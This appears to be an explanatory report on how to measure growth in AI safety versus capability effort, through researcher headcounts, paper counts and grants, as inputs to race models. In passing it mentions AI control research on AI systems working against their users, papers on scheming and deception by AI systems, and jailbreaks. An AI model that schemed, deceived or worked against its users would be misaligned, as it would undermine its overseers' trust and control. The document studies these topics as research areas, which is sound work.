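# Measuring how fast AI safety effort and AI capability effort grow, for use in race models

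## The inputs that models of safety and capability progress need

Capability effort is the people, money or computing power that companies, universities and charities devote to making artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, by training larger models, finding better training methods and running experiments. Safety effort is what they devote to making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, for instance by testing them for dangerous behaviour or working out what goes on inside them. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models in which the outcome, often the chance of a catastrophe, depends on how safety progress compares with capability progress. The term "race model" covers any such model, including those without rival companies.

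In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that proposal. In its core model, the capability frontier is the capability of the most advanced firm, and it rises at a speed between zero and one. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional readiness, rises at a fixed speed below one. No catastrophe can happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, catastrophe happens at some hazard rate, meaning the chance per unit of time that it happens given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rate stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further ahead. If the two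 start level, the threshold rises by 0.4 units a year and the frontier rises at the maximum speed of one, the frontier is 3 units ahead after five years.

People can measure effort by counting researchers, grants and chips, but nobody can observe the 0.4. Most of the difficulty in using race models is in estimating a speed of progress from those counts.

### Ratio, share and growth gap

Three figures describe the balance between safety and capability effort, and writers often use the wrong one in a model. The ratio of safety effort to capability effort describes the balance at one moment. The safety share is safety effort as a fraction of a stated total. The growth gap is the annual growth rate of safety effort minus that of capability effort, with both measured in the same unit.

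A safety share has to be quoted with the total it is measured against, because shares of different totals can differ in size and change differently over time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes a hypothetical laboratory that puts 50 percent of its compute (the processing power of its specialised chips) into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. The ratio of safety to capability compute is one to ten. Safety receives 5 percent of all compute, but 9 percent of research compute, which excludes the compute that serves customers. If the customer business grows until the split is 30 percent capability, 3 percent safety and 67 percent customers, the safety share of all compute falls to 3 percent, while the ratio and the safety share of research compute stay the same.

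Safety's share of compute also doesn't show how much compute safety research gets. Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much safety compute after six months and four times as much after a year. Compute for capability research, which also has a constant share, quadruples over the same year. Safety effort then grows by 300 percent a year, while the growth gap is zero.

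The simplest race model puts the ratio and the two growth rates together. Write R for the ratio today, g_s for the annual growth rate of safety effort and g_c for that of capability effort. After t years:

ratio = R × ((1 + g_s) / (1 + g_c))^t

Suppose, with invented figures, that safety effort starts at 5 units and grows by 60 percent a year, while capability effort starts at 100 units and grows by 40 percent. The ratio of safety to capability effort then rises by a seventh each year. After five years there are 52 units of safety effort and 538 of capability effort, so the ratio has risen from 0.05 to just under 0.10, but the absolute gap has widened from 95 units to about 485. Safety effort takes about 22 years to match capability effort. Two people looking at the same series can therefore sincerely disagree about whether safety is catching up, if one looks at the ratio and the other at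 the gap.

Even when the starting ratio is known, a model needs both growth rates, not just the gap between them. A gap of 20 percentage points raises the ratio by 20 percent a year if the rates are 20 and 0 percent, but by less than 7 percent a year if they are 220 and 200 percent. This difference matters in AI because compute can quadruple in a year.

Both growth rates must also measure the same kind of input. Growth in full-time equivalents (one person working full time, or several part-timers adding up to one) on safety cannot be compared with growth in dollars spent on capabilities. Even when the units match, the growth rates depend on how broadly inputs are counted. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for measuring how research effort turns into results, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out that in a new field narrow measures of input can grow far faster than broad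 ones because they start from a lower base. In computer chess, for example, one could count the people working on the leading chess engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. Similarly, a count of people in dedicated safety teams and a count of everyone whose work makes models less harmful could give quite different growth rates for the same years. Comparing a narrow safety count with a broad capability count would tend to make safety effort look as if it were growing faster, relative to capability effort, than it is.

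### From effort to progress

Even with perfect measurements of both growth rates, the ratio formula tracks effort, while a race model needs progress as an input. The history of computer chips shows how loosely the two can be connected. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that keeping chip density doubling at the same pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

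Economists describe this with a research equation that goes back to Charles Jones in 1995. In the notation of Erdil and colleagues it reads:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of knowledge or technology in the field, so the left side is its growth rate. I is research input at that moment, in people, dollars or compute. θ is a constant that sets overall research productivity. The exponent λ determines how much a larger input speeds up progress at a given moment. With λ = 0.5, quadrupling the staff only doubles the pace, because people duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β determines how much harder progress becomes as knowledge accumulates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same two exponents to AI research. It illustrates β with the example that researchers can remove duplicated text from web-scraped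 training data only once, after which they have to look for a less obvious improvement.

The steady state takes three lines. Let I grow at a constant rate g, and suppose A has settled into a constant growth rate g_A. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. The logarithm of the right side changes at the rate −β·g_A + λ·g, and setting that to zero gives:

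g_A = λ·g / β

The long-run growth rate of knowledge is g multiplied by λ/β, where g is the growth rate of input and λ/β is what economists call the returns to research effort. g is a continuously compounded rate, which differs noticeably from a yearly percentage when growth is fast. If input stops growing, knowledge still accumulates, but its proportional growth rate falls toward zero.

The long-run growth rate of knowledge doesn't depend on θ or the size of I, which affect only its level. On the steady path A is proportional to I^(λ/β), so a one-off doubling of effort eventually raises the level of knowledge by a factor of 2^(λ/β) but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. In a race model, a large single grant therefore narrows a deficit, while a permanently faster rate of hiring determines whether the deficit keeps widening.

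Equal growth in safety and capability effort may not produce equal progress, because β differs widely between fields. The 2017 working paper of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* estimates β at 0.2 for semiconductors and 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, with λ implicitly set to one. At those values, research input growing at 7 percent a year supports progress of 35 percent a year in semiconductors, but only about 2 percent in a field with the economy-wide β.

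For AI, the capability side at least has a working figure for returns. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32 for software research. This gives returns (λ/β) of 1.25, in line with what Erdil and co-workers had estimated in areas such as computer vision and computer chess. If safety research has the same λ but faster diminishing returns, with an illustrative guess of β = 0.8, its returns are 0.5. If input on both sides then grows by 50 percent a year for a decade, with both fields already on their steady paths, input rises 58-fold on each side and the ratio of efforts stays constant. Capability knowledge, however, rises about 159-fold and safety knowledge less than eightfold. For safety knowledge to grow as fast as capability knowledge, safety input would have to grow by about 176 percent a year, a growth gap of 126 percentage points. In general, the two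 sides break even when λ·g/β is the same for both, which means a growth gap of zero only if the two fields have the same returns.

The estimate of 1.25 is not very reliable. *GATE* gives β an uncertainty of roughly a factor of ten. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that such estimates may be too high, because they come from years in which compute was growing fast and may credit researchers with gains that more compute made possible. Erdil and colleagues are more pessimistic about the method, reporting that often no available measure of input explains the data significantly better than assuming that input has no effect (λ = 0). The usual shortcut, dividing the growth rate of output by that of input, is sound when a field is on its steady growth path but can mislead otherwise, and a young field growing from almost nothing may well not be on that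 path.

The problem is worse for safety research, because there is no agreed measure to use as A. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion to the compute-allocation paper, proposes measuring safety knowledge by the protection it gives, so that each additional unit cuts the hazard rate by the same proportion, but notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in those terms. The choice of scale also affects the growth rate. The steady-state formula holds for a quantity that grows exponentially when its inputs do. If safety knowledge in Gan's units rises by a fixed amount each year, its growth rate falls, while the protection factor (the number by which the hazard rate has been divided) grows exponentially. It is unclear which of the two belongs in the equation as A, a question that Erdil and colleagues regard as open in many fields. Even if safety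 knowledge and capability grow by the same percentage, we can't conclude that risk is constant unless the model also specifies how the two combine to produce it.

Measures of safety effort also depend on what counts as safety work. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that research presented as safety work can fail to make "substantive differential safety progress" when the safety scores it improves rise with general capability anyway. Such work should be counted partly as capability effort. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) had earlier urged researchers to improve a "safety-capabilities ratio". This compares a system's safety with its capability, rather than the staff and money spent on each, so a field could double its ratio of safety effort to capability effort without changing the safety-capabilities ratio.

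Safety progress can also depend on capability progress. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes an argument, popular with people who favour speed, that safety research advances mainly when capability does, because researchers then have more powerful systems to study and to use for safety work. If so, θ for safety in the research equation would rise with the level of capability. Slowing capability would then slow safety too, so it would be wrong to model them with separate equations and separate growth rates. We cannot determine the strength of this link from the effort data.

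### Yearly effort and accumulated knowledge

Budgets, headcounts and chip-hours per year are flows. What protects anyone is a stock: the methods, tools and understanding that past effort has left behind. The research equation already contains the distinction. Rearranged and added up over time, it becomes

A(t)^β − A(0)^β = β × θ × (the sum of I^λ over all the years from 0 to t)

and this year's effort is only the last term in the sum.

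Say a field has spent 100 units a year on capability for ten years and 5 on safety, and in year eleven safety spending jumps to 100. The ratio of flows is now one to one. The ratio of accumulated effort is 150 to 1,100, or about 14 percent, and after five more years of equal spending it is still only 41 percent. (This sets λ to one and lets nothing go out of date.)

If annual effort has always grown at a constant rate g, the accumulated total equals the current annual effort divided by g. A field growing at 20 percent a year has therefore accumulated five years' worth of effort at its current level, and a field growing at 50 percent has accumulated two. So the faster safety effort has been growing, the more a comparison of this year's budgets overstates how much safety work exists.

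Race models also depend on whether old safety knowledge stays useful. Gan's baseline assumes that knowledge never decays and that it protects against stronger models as well as it did against the ones it came from. Safety knowledge gained early is then worth more than the same knowledge gained late, because it lowers every later hazard. Gan also tries versions in which knowledge decays or transfers poorly. A technique for inspecting one generation of models that fails on the next would be a clear example. The more such techniques there are, the closer the stock of useful knowledge comes to only what was produced in the last year or two.

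The same model shows why a measure of effort must match the equation it is used in. In Gan's model, the pace of capability research depends on the amount of compute it uses, while safety learning depends on the share of compute that safety receives. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns. The model therefore needs the shares, total compute growth and a figure for safety productivity, rather than a growth gap measured in chip-hours. Gan fits the productivity figure to forecasters' judgments for lack of measurements.

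### Effort as an assumption and effort as a result

The models described so far take measured effort as an input and project it forward. Other models derive effort from the incentives of the people who decide on it. These models need costs and payoffs as inputs, but not a growth rate for capability effort, which is one of the things they are meant to explain.

An early example is a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Several teams compete once to build a transformative AI system. Each has some capability and chooses a level of safety, and more safety lowers its score. The team with the highest score wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to the safety level it chose. A parameter called enmity, between zero and one, measures how bad each team thinks a rival's win would be. At one,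 the team considers it as bad as a disaster. Each team gains by reducing its own safety slightly, which pushes the others to reduce theirs. The amount of safety effort is an output of the model, determined by the number of teams, the spread of their capabilities and their enmity.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) apply similar reasoning to companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as people at all kinds of tasks. In their model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts the industry toward speed and increases the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also raises the risk depends on how many companies there are.

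In the full version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can adjust their speed at every moment. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the hazard is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint from a level start is not. At intermediate hazard, both racing and pacing are equilibria. At high hazard, only pacing is an equilibrium of these two. Faster safety progress favours pacing, but in the linear case a race is still possible even when safety progresses at very close to the maximum speed of development. The model derives the firms' capability effort but takes a fixed speed of safety progress as an input.

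That hybrid exposes a weakness in the ratio formula, which holds g_c fixed when g_s rises. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, faster safety progress can move the firms from racing to pacing, which also changes capability growth. Growth rates measured today depend on how many companies are competing and how much profit they expect, so extrapolating those rates ten years ahead assumes that these conditions last.

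Models that derive effort need inputs that are even harder to obtain, such as enmity, on which there is no systematic data. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how much can depend on payoffs alone. They write out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 for holding back alone. Only the order of the numbers matters, and with that order racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. They argue that the order is wrong because proponents of racing leave out most of the catastrophic risk that it creates for the country that races. Counting researchers doesn't help resolve that dispute, but effort data can still test the predictions of such models. For example, if a model predicts that new entrants pull resources out of safety, the safety share of effort should fall as companies enter.

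Wealth, as well as competition, can determine effort. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes economic growth models by Jones and by Aschenbrenner in which inventors choose between conventional and safety technology, and a society that grows rich enough shifts toward safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) build on the same link between wealth and willingness to pay for safety in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Their model requires estimates of how strongly the hazard rate responds to consumption and to the output that a society gives up for safety. A survey of AI laboratories would not supply these two elasticities.

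The table matches each kind of model with what someone would have to measure or assume before running it.

| Kind of model | Where effort comes from | Inputs it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio formula | Assumed | Starting ratio; both growth rates, in the same unit |
| Research equation for each side | Assumed | Both growth rates; λ and β for each side; starting stocks of knowledge if the fields are not yet on their steady paths |
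| Compute allocation (Gan) | A regulator sets the shares | Safety and capability shares of compute; growth of total compute; productivity of safety research; hazard rate at each capability level |
| Contest between companies (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | Derived from competition | Number of companies; resources of each; value of winning; cost of catastrophe |
| Choice of speed over time (Fudenberg and Koh) | Capability derived, safety assumed | Profit from one's own and the rival's capability; discount rate; hazard rate; speed of safety progress |
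| Growth and risk (Trammell and Aschenbrenner) | Derived from wealth and preferences | Response of the hazard rate to consumption and to safety spending; willingness to pay for survival |

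## Counting safety researchers and their papers

The most direct measure of safety effort is the number of people who do the work. No census or professional register counts them, so estimating the number means listing the employers and guessing how many safety researchers each one has. Stephen McAleese did this in two posts on the online forum LessWrong. The 2022 post estimated about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical safety research and about 100 in non-technical safety work. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the two groups at about 600 and 500.

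Technical research here means experiments and theory, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous abilities. Non-technical work is mostly policy, governance and advocacy. AI safety in the 2022 post means work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). This definition excludes work on topics such as biased algorithms and self-driving cars.

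In the 2025 post, McAleese describes the FTE figures as intuitive guesses, made after looking at each organisation's founding year, team page, LinkedIn and published research. The 2025 technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs. The largest entries are the British government's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40 and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, with 31. More than half of the entries have five people or fewer. Guesses for the same organisation can differ widely. The first version of the list included the research group Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40, and after a reader noticed, a single entry of 30 replaced them.

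### One dataset, several growth rates

McAleese's data support several quite different growth rates.

| What is compared | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| Technical researchers since 2000, curve fitted in 2022 | 28% |
| Technical FTEs from 2010 to 2025, curve fitted in 2025 | 21% |
| Technical totals, as counted in 2022 and in 2025 | 26% |
| Technical totals for 2022 and 2025, both from the 2025 list | 16% |
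| Overall totals (400 and 1,100), as counted in 2022 and in 2025 | 40% |

Over ten years, growth of 16 percent a year multiplies the workforce by about 4, and growth of 40 percent by about 29.

The two fitted curves differ partly because McAleese changed the method for estimating staff numbers in past years. For most organisations, McAleese had only the founding date and current headcount. In 2022, McAleese assumed that each organisation started with about one person and grew linearly to its current headcount. The 2025 method instead assumes that each organisation had its current headcount in every year since its founding.

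An invented field of two organisations shows the effect of each rule. The older one opens in 2015 with 2 people and grows at a steady rate to 40 in 2025. The younger one opens in 2020 with 4 people and has 20 in 2025.

| | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | Growth per year, 2015–2025 | Growth per year, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True staff | 2 | 13 | 60 | 41% | 36% |
| Present staff assigned to all years (2025 rule) | 40 | 60 | 60 | 4% | 0% |
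| Equal steps up from one person (2022 rule) | 1 | 21.5 | 60 | 51% | 23% |

Under the 2025 rule, an existing organisation never grows, so the total rises only when someone founds a new one, and the trend omits all hiring at older organisations. The ramp is better, but it exaggerates growth over the whole decade because it starts from a single person. It also understates growth in the last five years because it spreads recent hiring evenly over the organisation's life. McAleese adds that a ramp would also be wrong for organisations that grow quickly and then level off.

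The real list shows Google DeepMind with 30 technical safety FTEs and a founding date of 2010, so the back-dated series has DeepMind employing 30 safety researchers in its first year. The only other organisations on the list that existed in 2010 are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with 10 each. Growing from those 50 people to 604 in fifteen years requires a rate of 18 percent a year. If DeepMind had no safety staff in 2010, the starting total is 20 and the growth rate is 26 percent. This one entry changes the estimated growth rate by as much as the choice between the two fitted curves does.

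A reader who was around the field in 2015 objected that at most 30 people were doing this kind of research then, not the roughly 50 in the series. McAleese agreed that the figure was too high and gave DeepMind's entry as an example of why. Growth from 30 people in 2015 to 604 in 2025 would be about 35 percent a year.

The same problem affects recent years. The entries on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs for that year, but McAleese counted only about 300 at the time. The table of rates gives growth of 16 percent a year, which is the increase from 386 in 2022 to 604 in 2025. The gap between the two 2022 counts is due partly to back-dating and partly to the list becoming longer. The 2025 list has 39 entries that were active in 2022, nearly twice as many as the 20 or so organisations McAleese knew of that year.

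The rule can also make growth appear to slow when it hasn't. One reader thought the curve had begun to flatten in 2025. McAleese replied that the data ended in September and so missed organisations founded later in the year. That is true, but the data would also have missed any hiring at existing organisations. The only growth the data could show for 2025 was the 24 FTEs at listed organisations founded that year.

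The most usable of the technical rates is 26 percent, because it compares the two totals as McAleese counted them, without back-dating. This comparison is also imperfect, because the 2022 total included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, among them independent researchers and academics, and the 2025 total has no such category. Excluding those 80 people lowers the 2022 total to about 220 and raises the growth rate to 40 percent a year. That rate is probably too high, since some of the 80 must now appear in the university groups that the longer list includes.

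Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours provides an independent check. In 2022 he counted roughly ten technical groups of ten researchers each, or about 100 in total, up from his estimate of about 30 in 2017. His 2022 total is a third of McAleese's, but his two figures imply growth of 27 percent a year. A narrower count can give a similar growth rate if it stays equally narrow from year to year.

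The 40 percent rate for the overall totals is less reliable because it depends on the non-technical count, which rose from about 100 to 500 in three years (71 percent a year). Much of that increase comes from a wider definition. The 2022 post counted researchers, while the 2025 list includes campaign groups such as Pause AI, with 20 FTEs, and the European Union's AI Office, with 50. Organizations on the 2025 list that existed by 2022 add up to 294 FTEs, nearly three times McAleese's 2022 count. That count was itself disputed. One reader of the 2022 post went through the institutes and counted about 55, because several of them had few people working on AI safety. In 2025 a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which is listed at 25 FTEs, estimated that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was about risks from advanced AI.

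McAleese describes non-technical growth as roughly 30 percent a year but fitted a straight line to the headcount. A straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth falls as the field gets larger. A model that compounds 30 percent for a decade would give a much higher headcount than the line.

*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, from January 2023, puts the total at 400 people, the same as McAleese's first count, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of the 400 are technical. It also estimates, with even less confidence, that about 800 people work in complementary roles. Because the interval for the 400 is so wide, the growth rate is uncertain too. Growth to 1,100 in 2025 was 76 percent a year if the true number in 2022 was 200, and 3 percent a year if it was 1,000.

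### People the headcounts miss

Several readers thought McAleese's estimates for the company teams were too low. The technical list has 30 FTEs at DeepMind, 40 at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI, but one reader wrote that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 members. McAleese replied that the company figures come from research agendas and publications and cover only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. McAleese conceded that the figures could be too low because these companies had grown quickly and may have many employees who work on safety part of the time.

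A March 2026 estimate is several times higher. It comes from a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), which calls it rough. According to a summary of the column, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the safety staff are at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind together.

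One count has 15 people at OpenAI and the other has about 200. Hiring between September 2025 and March 2026 cannot explain a thirteenfold difference, so the two counts probably cover different jobs. Mentat points out that the column does not define a safety role, which could mean alignment research, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, moderating harmful use or writing policy. McAleese's 15 is closer to the size of a single specialised group, such as OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems much more capable than people and had about 20 members in 2023.

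The 3.4 percent is a share of all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026, and the share would fall if it hired mostly for sales and support. The figure is also a single estimate, so it gives no growth rate, and its method is undisclosed.

The list also misses some university researchers. It gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley 10 FTEs, but a researcher there estimated that the center has 18 technical safety staff. The researcher added that many academics do safety work without belonging to anything called a safety organisation, and that Chinese institutes were missing from the list. McAleese, who had found organisations through Google searches and an AI research tool and then visited their websites, accepted that the post counts people at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the field.

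Another reader noticed that each revision raised the figures for earlier years. McAleese's 2022 series included fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, and the 2025 version includes more than 100. The reader suggested that McAleese keeps discovering people who have been in the field for years, and that if the pattern continues, the true number is 50 to 100 percent higher than the current count. McAleese answered that the new list covers more organisations and that the back-dating rule had changed. The rule change explains the higher past figures well, because it raises them without affecting the present count. But the longer list is what we would expect if the reader is right.

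If the true number of technical researchers in 2025 was 50 to 100 percent higher than McAleese's count of about 600, it was between about 900 and 1,200. Replacing McAleese's 85 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind with Olson's 373 raises the count to about 890, close to the lower end of that range. Some of the 373 would not meet McAleese's definition of a technical researcher, but adding the missing academics would raise the count again. A total of around 1,000 seems more likely than 600.

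The undercount distorts the growth rate used in a race model only if the share of researchers missed changed over time. If McAleese missed half of the researchers in both years, the growth rate is still 26 percent. If the 2022 count was complete and the 2025 count missed half, the field grew from 300 to 1,200, or 59 percent a year. If McAleese searched harder the second time and missed a smaller share, true growth was slower than 26 percent. The longer list suggests that the undercount shrank, but the company and university figures suggest that it grew.

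Nobody appears to have repeated the full count in 2026, but research fellowships in AI safety were on course to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, about twice McAleese's total for the whole field a year earlier. These fellowships are mostly short training programmes with a mentor. MATS, one of the most selective, reports that 80 percent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. If only one in five of the 2026 graduates found a full-time job in AI safety, they would add 400 to 500 people to the field, growth of around 40 percent in one year. The growth could well be lower, because some people complete more than one fellowship and organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise the juniors they already have.

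### Safety's share of publications

Papers are public and dated, so we can count those from past years, such as 2016, instead of guessing. Counting papers also includes work by people outside the listed safety organisations. The difficulty is deciding which papers are about safety.

The largest count of this kind comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In 2024 ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 articles related to AI safety were published from 2017 to 2022, and that the annual number grew by 315 percent over that period. A year later ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covered 2018 to 2023 and found about 45,000 articles and growth of 312 percent. Both growth figures correspond to 33 percent a year. Safety's share of all AI research stayed at about 2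 percent in both reports because AI research as a whole was growing at a similar pace.

In 2026 ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extended the data to 2024. ETO's figures for individual countries and topics imply that safety makes up a little under 3 percent of AI research. ETO's country data include 11,829 safety articles by authors in the United States from 2019 to 2024, or 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. The announcement puts AI research with medical uses at nearly 200,000 articles, roughly 10 percent of all AI research, so the total for AI must be near 2 million. Some of the apparent rise in safety's share from 2 percent may come from rounding or from changes ETO made to its underlying database.

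Growth varies widely by country. Between 2019 and 2024, safety articles with American authors increased by 66 percent, or 11 percent a year. Chinese output grew by 365 percent (36 percent a year) and Indian output nearly sixteenfold. McAleese's list consists mainly of American and British organisations, so the two measures cover different groups of people.

They also cover different kinds of work. ETO defines safety research as work aimed at making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real conditions, with few harmful side effects. This includes research on explainable AI, biased training data, and robustness (reliable behaviour when inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or malicious). It excludes research agendas and most work on public policy, so the hundreds of policy staff on McAleese's list would contribute little to ETO's totals. The 45,000 articles in the second report average 7,500 a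 year. To produce that many, each of McAleese's 400 researchers in 2022 would have had to write about 19.

ETO's method also introduces errors. Staff at the Georgetown centre labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, mostly based on keywords, to predict those labels. It kept the rules with a precision of at least 74 percent, so up to about one in four of the articles a rule flagged were not about safety. ETO used these rules to label a much larger set of articles, trained a classifier on that set, and used the classifier to sort every English-language AI article in the database. ETO also considered year of publication as a clue for its rules. If a rule treats recent articles as more likely to be about safety, some of the upward trend comes from the rule.

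False positives have the opposite effect on the share. Suppose safety's true share of AI papers triples from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, and a classifier finds every safety paper but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The measured share then rises by only two thirds, from 1.5 to 2.5 percent. When a subject is a small part of a large literature, mistaken flags grow with the literature and make the subject's share look steadier than it is. ETO's constant 2 percent is therefore weak evidence that safety, in the narrower sense that race models use, has kept a constant share.

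A narrower classification of conference papers gives a very different trend. The three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 through 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. A language model sorted them by title and abstract, with separate classes for fairness and for explainability and reliability, so those subjects did not count as safety.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
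|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety papers at these conferences increased more than fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, or 149 percent a year, while McAleese's count of technical researchers doubled. The number of safety papers per technical researcher therefore rose from about 0.17 to more than 1.2. In a 2022 post, McAleese had expected the number of papers to rise in proportion to the number of researchers.

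Most of the difference comes from authors outside the organisations that McAleese counts. A search of the papers' affiliations and acknowledgments found a known safety organisation, training programme or funder behind 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, but only 150 of the 954 available from 2026. The search misses perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change the pattern. The number of papers with such a link rose thirtyfold, while the number without one rose about 200-fold. This strongly supports the objection that a list of safety organisations leaves out academics, and suggests that the undercount is growing.

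The safety workforce did not necessarily grow by 149 percent a year. A doctoral student who publishes one paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and two on image recognition adds one safety paper but perhaps only a third of an FTE. Counts of conference papers also omit much of the work of specialised organisations, which often publish reports and blog posts instead. Only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers concern AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. McAleese lists 10 FTEs at Redwood Research, the best-known group in that area.

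An earlier study, *Understanding AI Alignment Research* (2022), tried to cover the informal literature as well by counting both preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. The combined number rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, which is growth of at least 82 percent a year. But forum posts grew much faster than preprints, and a post can contain anything from a year's research to an afternoon's thoughts. The low starting point also affects the growth rate, as Erdil and colleagues describe for narrow measures of new fields.

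Publications can also give a rough picture of individual companies, for which there are no reliable headcounts. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. A possible explanation given in the analysis is that Anthropic's product and capability teams began to publish more while safety research kept its share of the actual work. According to the analysis, the levels are also hard to compare between companies, because a post on a company's front page is different from a paper in an index. A trend within one company is more informative, but it measures what the company chose to publicise.

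### Relabelling and AI-written papers

All of these counts depend on how researchers describe their work. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year on robustness, and over four years the share whose abstracts mention AI safety rises from 10 to 50 percent. A classifier applied to abstracts would show safety research growing by about 50 percent a year, even though the amount of robustness research stayed the same. Researchers have reasons to adopt the safety label when funders and conferences take an interest in safety.

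Counts based on labels that people choose for themselves are the most likely to rise without a change in what people research. McAleese found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, an increase of 88 percent a year, and took this as evidence that the field had grown. The field probably had grown, but a political scientist can easily add the tag without changing what they study. In 2022, only about eight of the 45 worked outside the organisations McAleese had already listed.

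Relabelling distorts narrow measures more than broad ones. ETO's definition includes robustness whatever the authors call it, so relabelling barely changes ETO's totals, but it could change the conference counts considerably. That may explain some of the contrast between ETO's nearly flat share and the steep rise at the conferences. It can hardly explain most of the rise, because the conference papers include work on subjects such as scheming and deception by AI systems, on which almost nobody had published before.

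Some research on safety topics is also partly capability work. About a fifth of the conference safety papers are on alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as people want. The same methods tend to make a model more useful to customers, which is the problem that *Safetywashing* raised. Counting all of these papers as safety effort overstates the safety share.

AI systems that help write papers make paper counts a less reliable measure of the number of researchers. If these tools double the number of papers per researcher in two years, the count grows by 41 percent a year with no new researchers. Using safety's share of papers instead of the number removes this effect only if safety and capability researchers gain equally from the tools, and they may not. Many safety papers test an existing model on a new set of prompts, which an AI system can largely do by itself, while a paper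 on a new way to train large models needs experiments that use a lot of computing power. If safety researchers gain more, safety's share of papers would rise faster than its share of researchers.

For a race model that measures effort in people, older paper counts are more useful than recent ones. Up to about 2023, a rise in papers meant that more people were writing about safety, or that the same people had started labeling their work as safety. In 2025 and 2026, a rise could also mean that AI was doing more of the writing, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

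## Adding up the money given for safety work

Grants are better documented than hiring. Several foundations that fund AI safety work publish the recipient, size and date of each grant, so anyone can add up a past year's grants without guessing at team sizes. Published figures give $1.75 million for 2014 and about $1.8 billion for 2026, a thousandfold rise, or 78 percent a year for twelve years. That rate shouldn't be used in a race model, because the 2014 figure is what two small institutes spent, while the 2026 figure is mostly pledges and includes money for biosecurity and other work outside AI safety.

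### Ten years of totals

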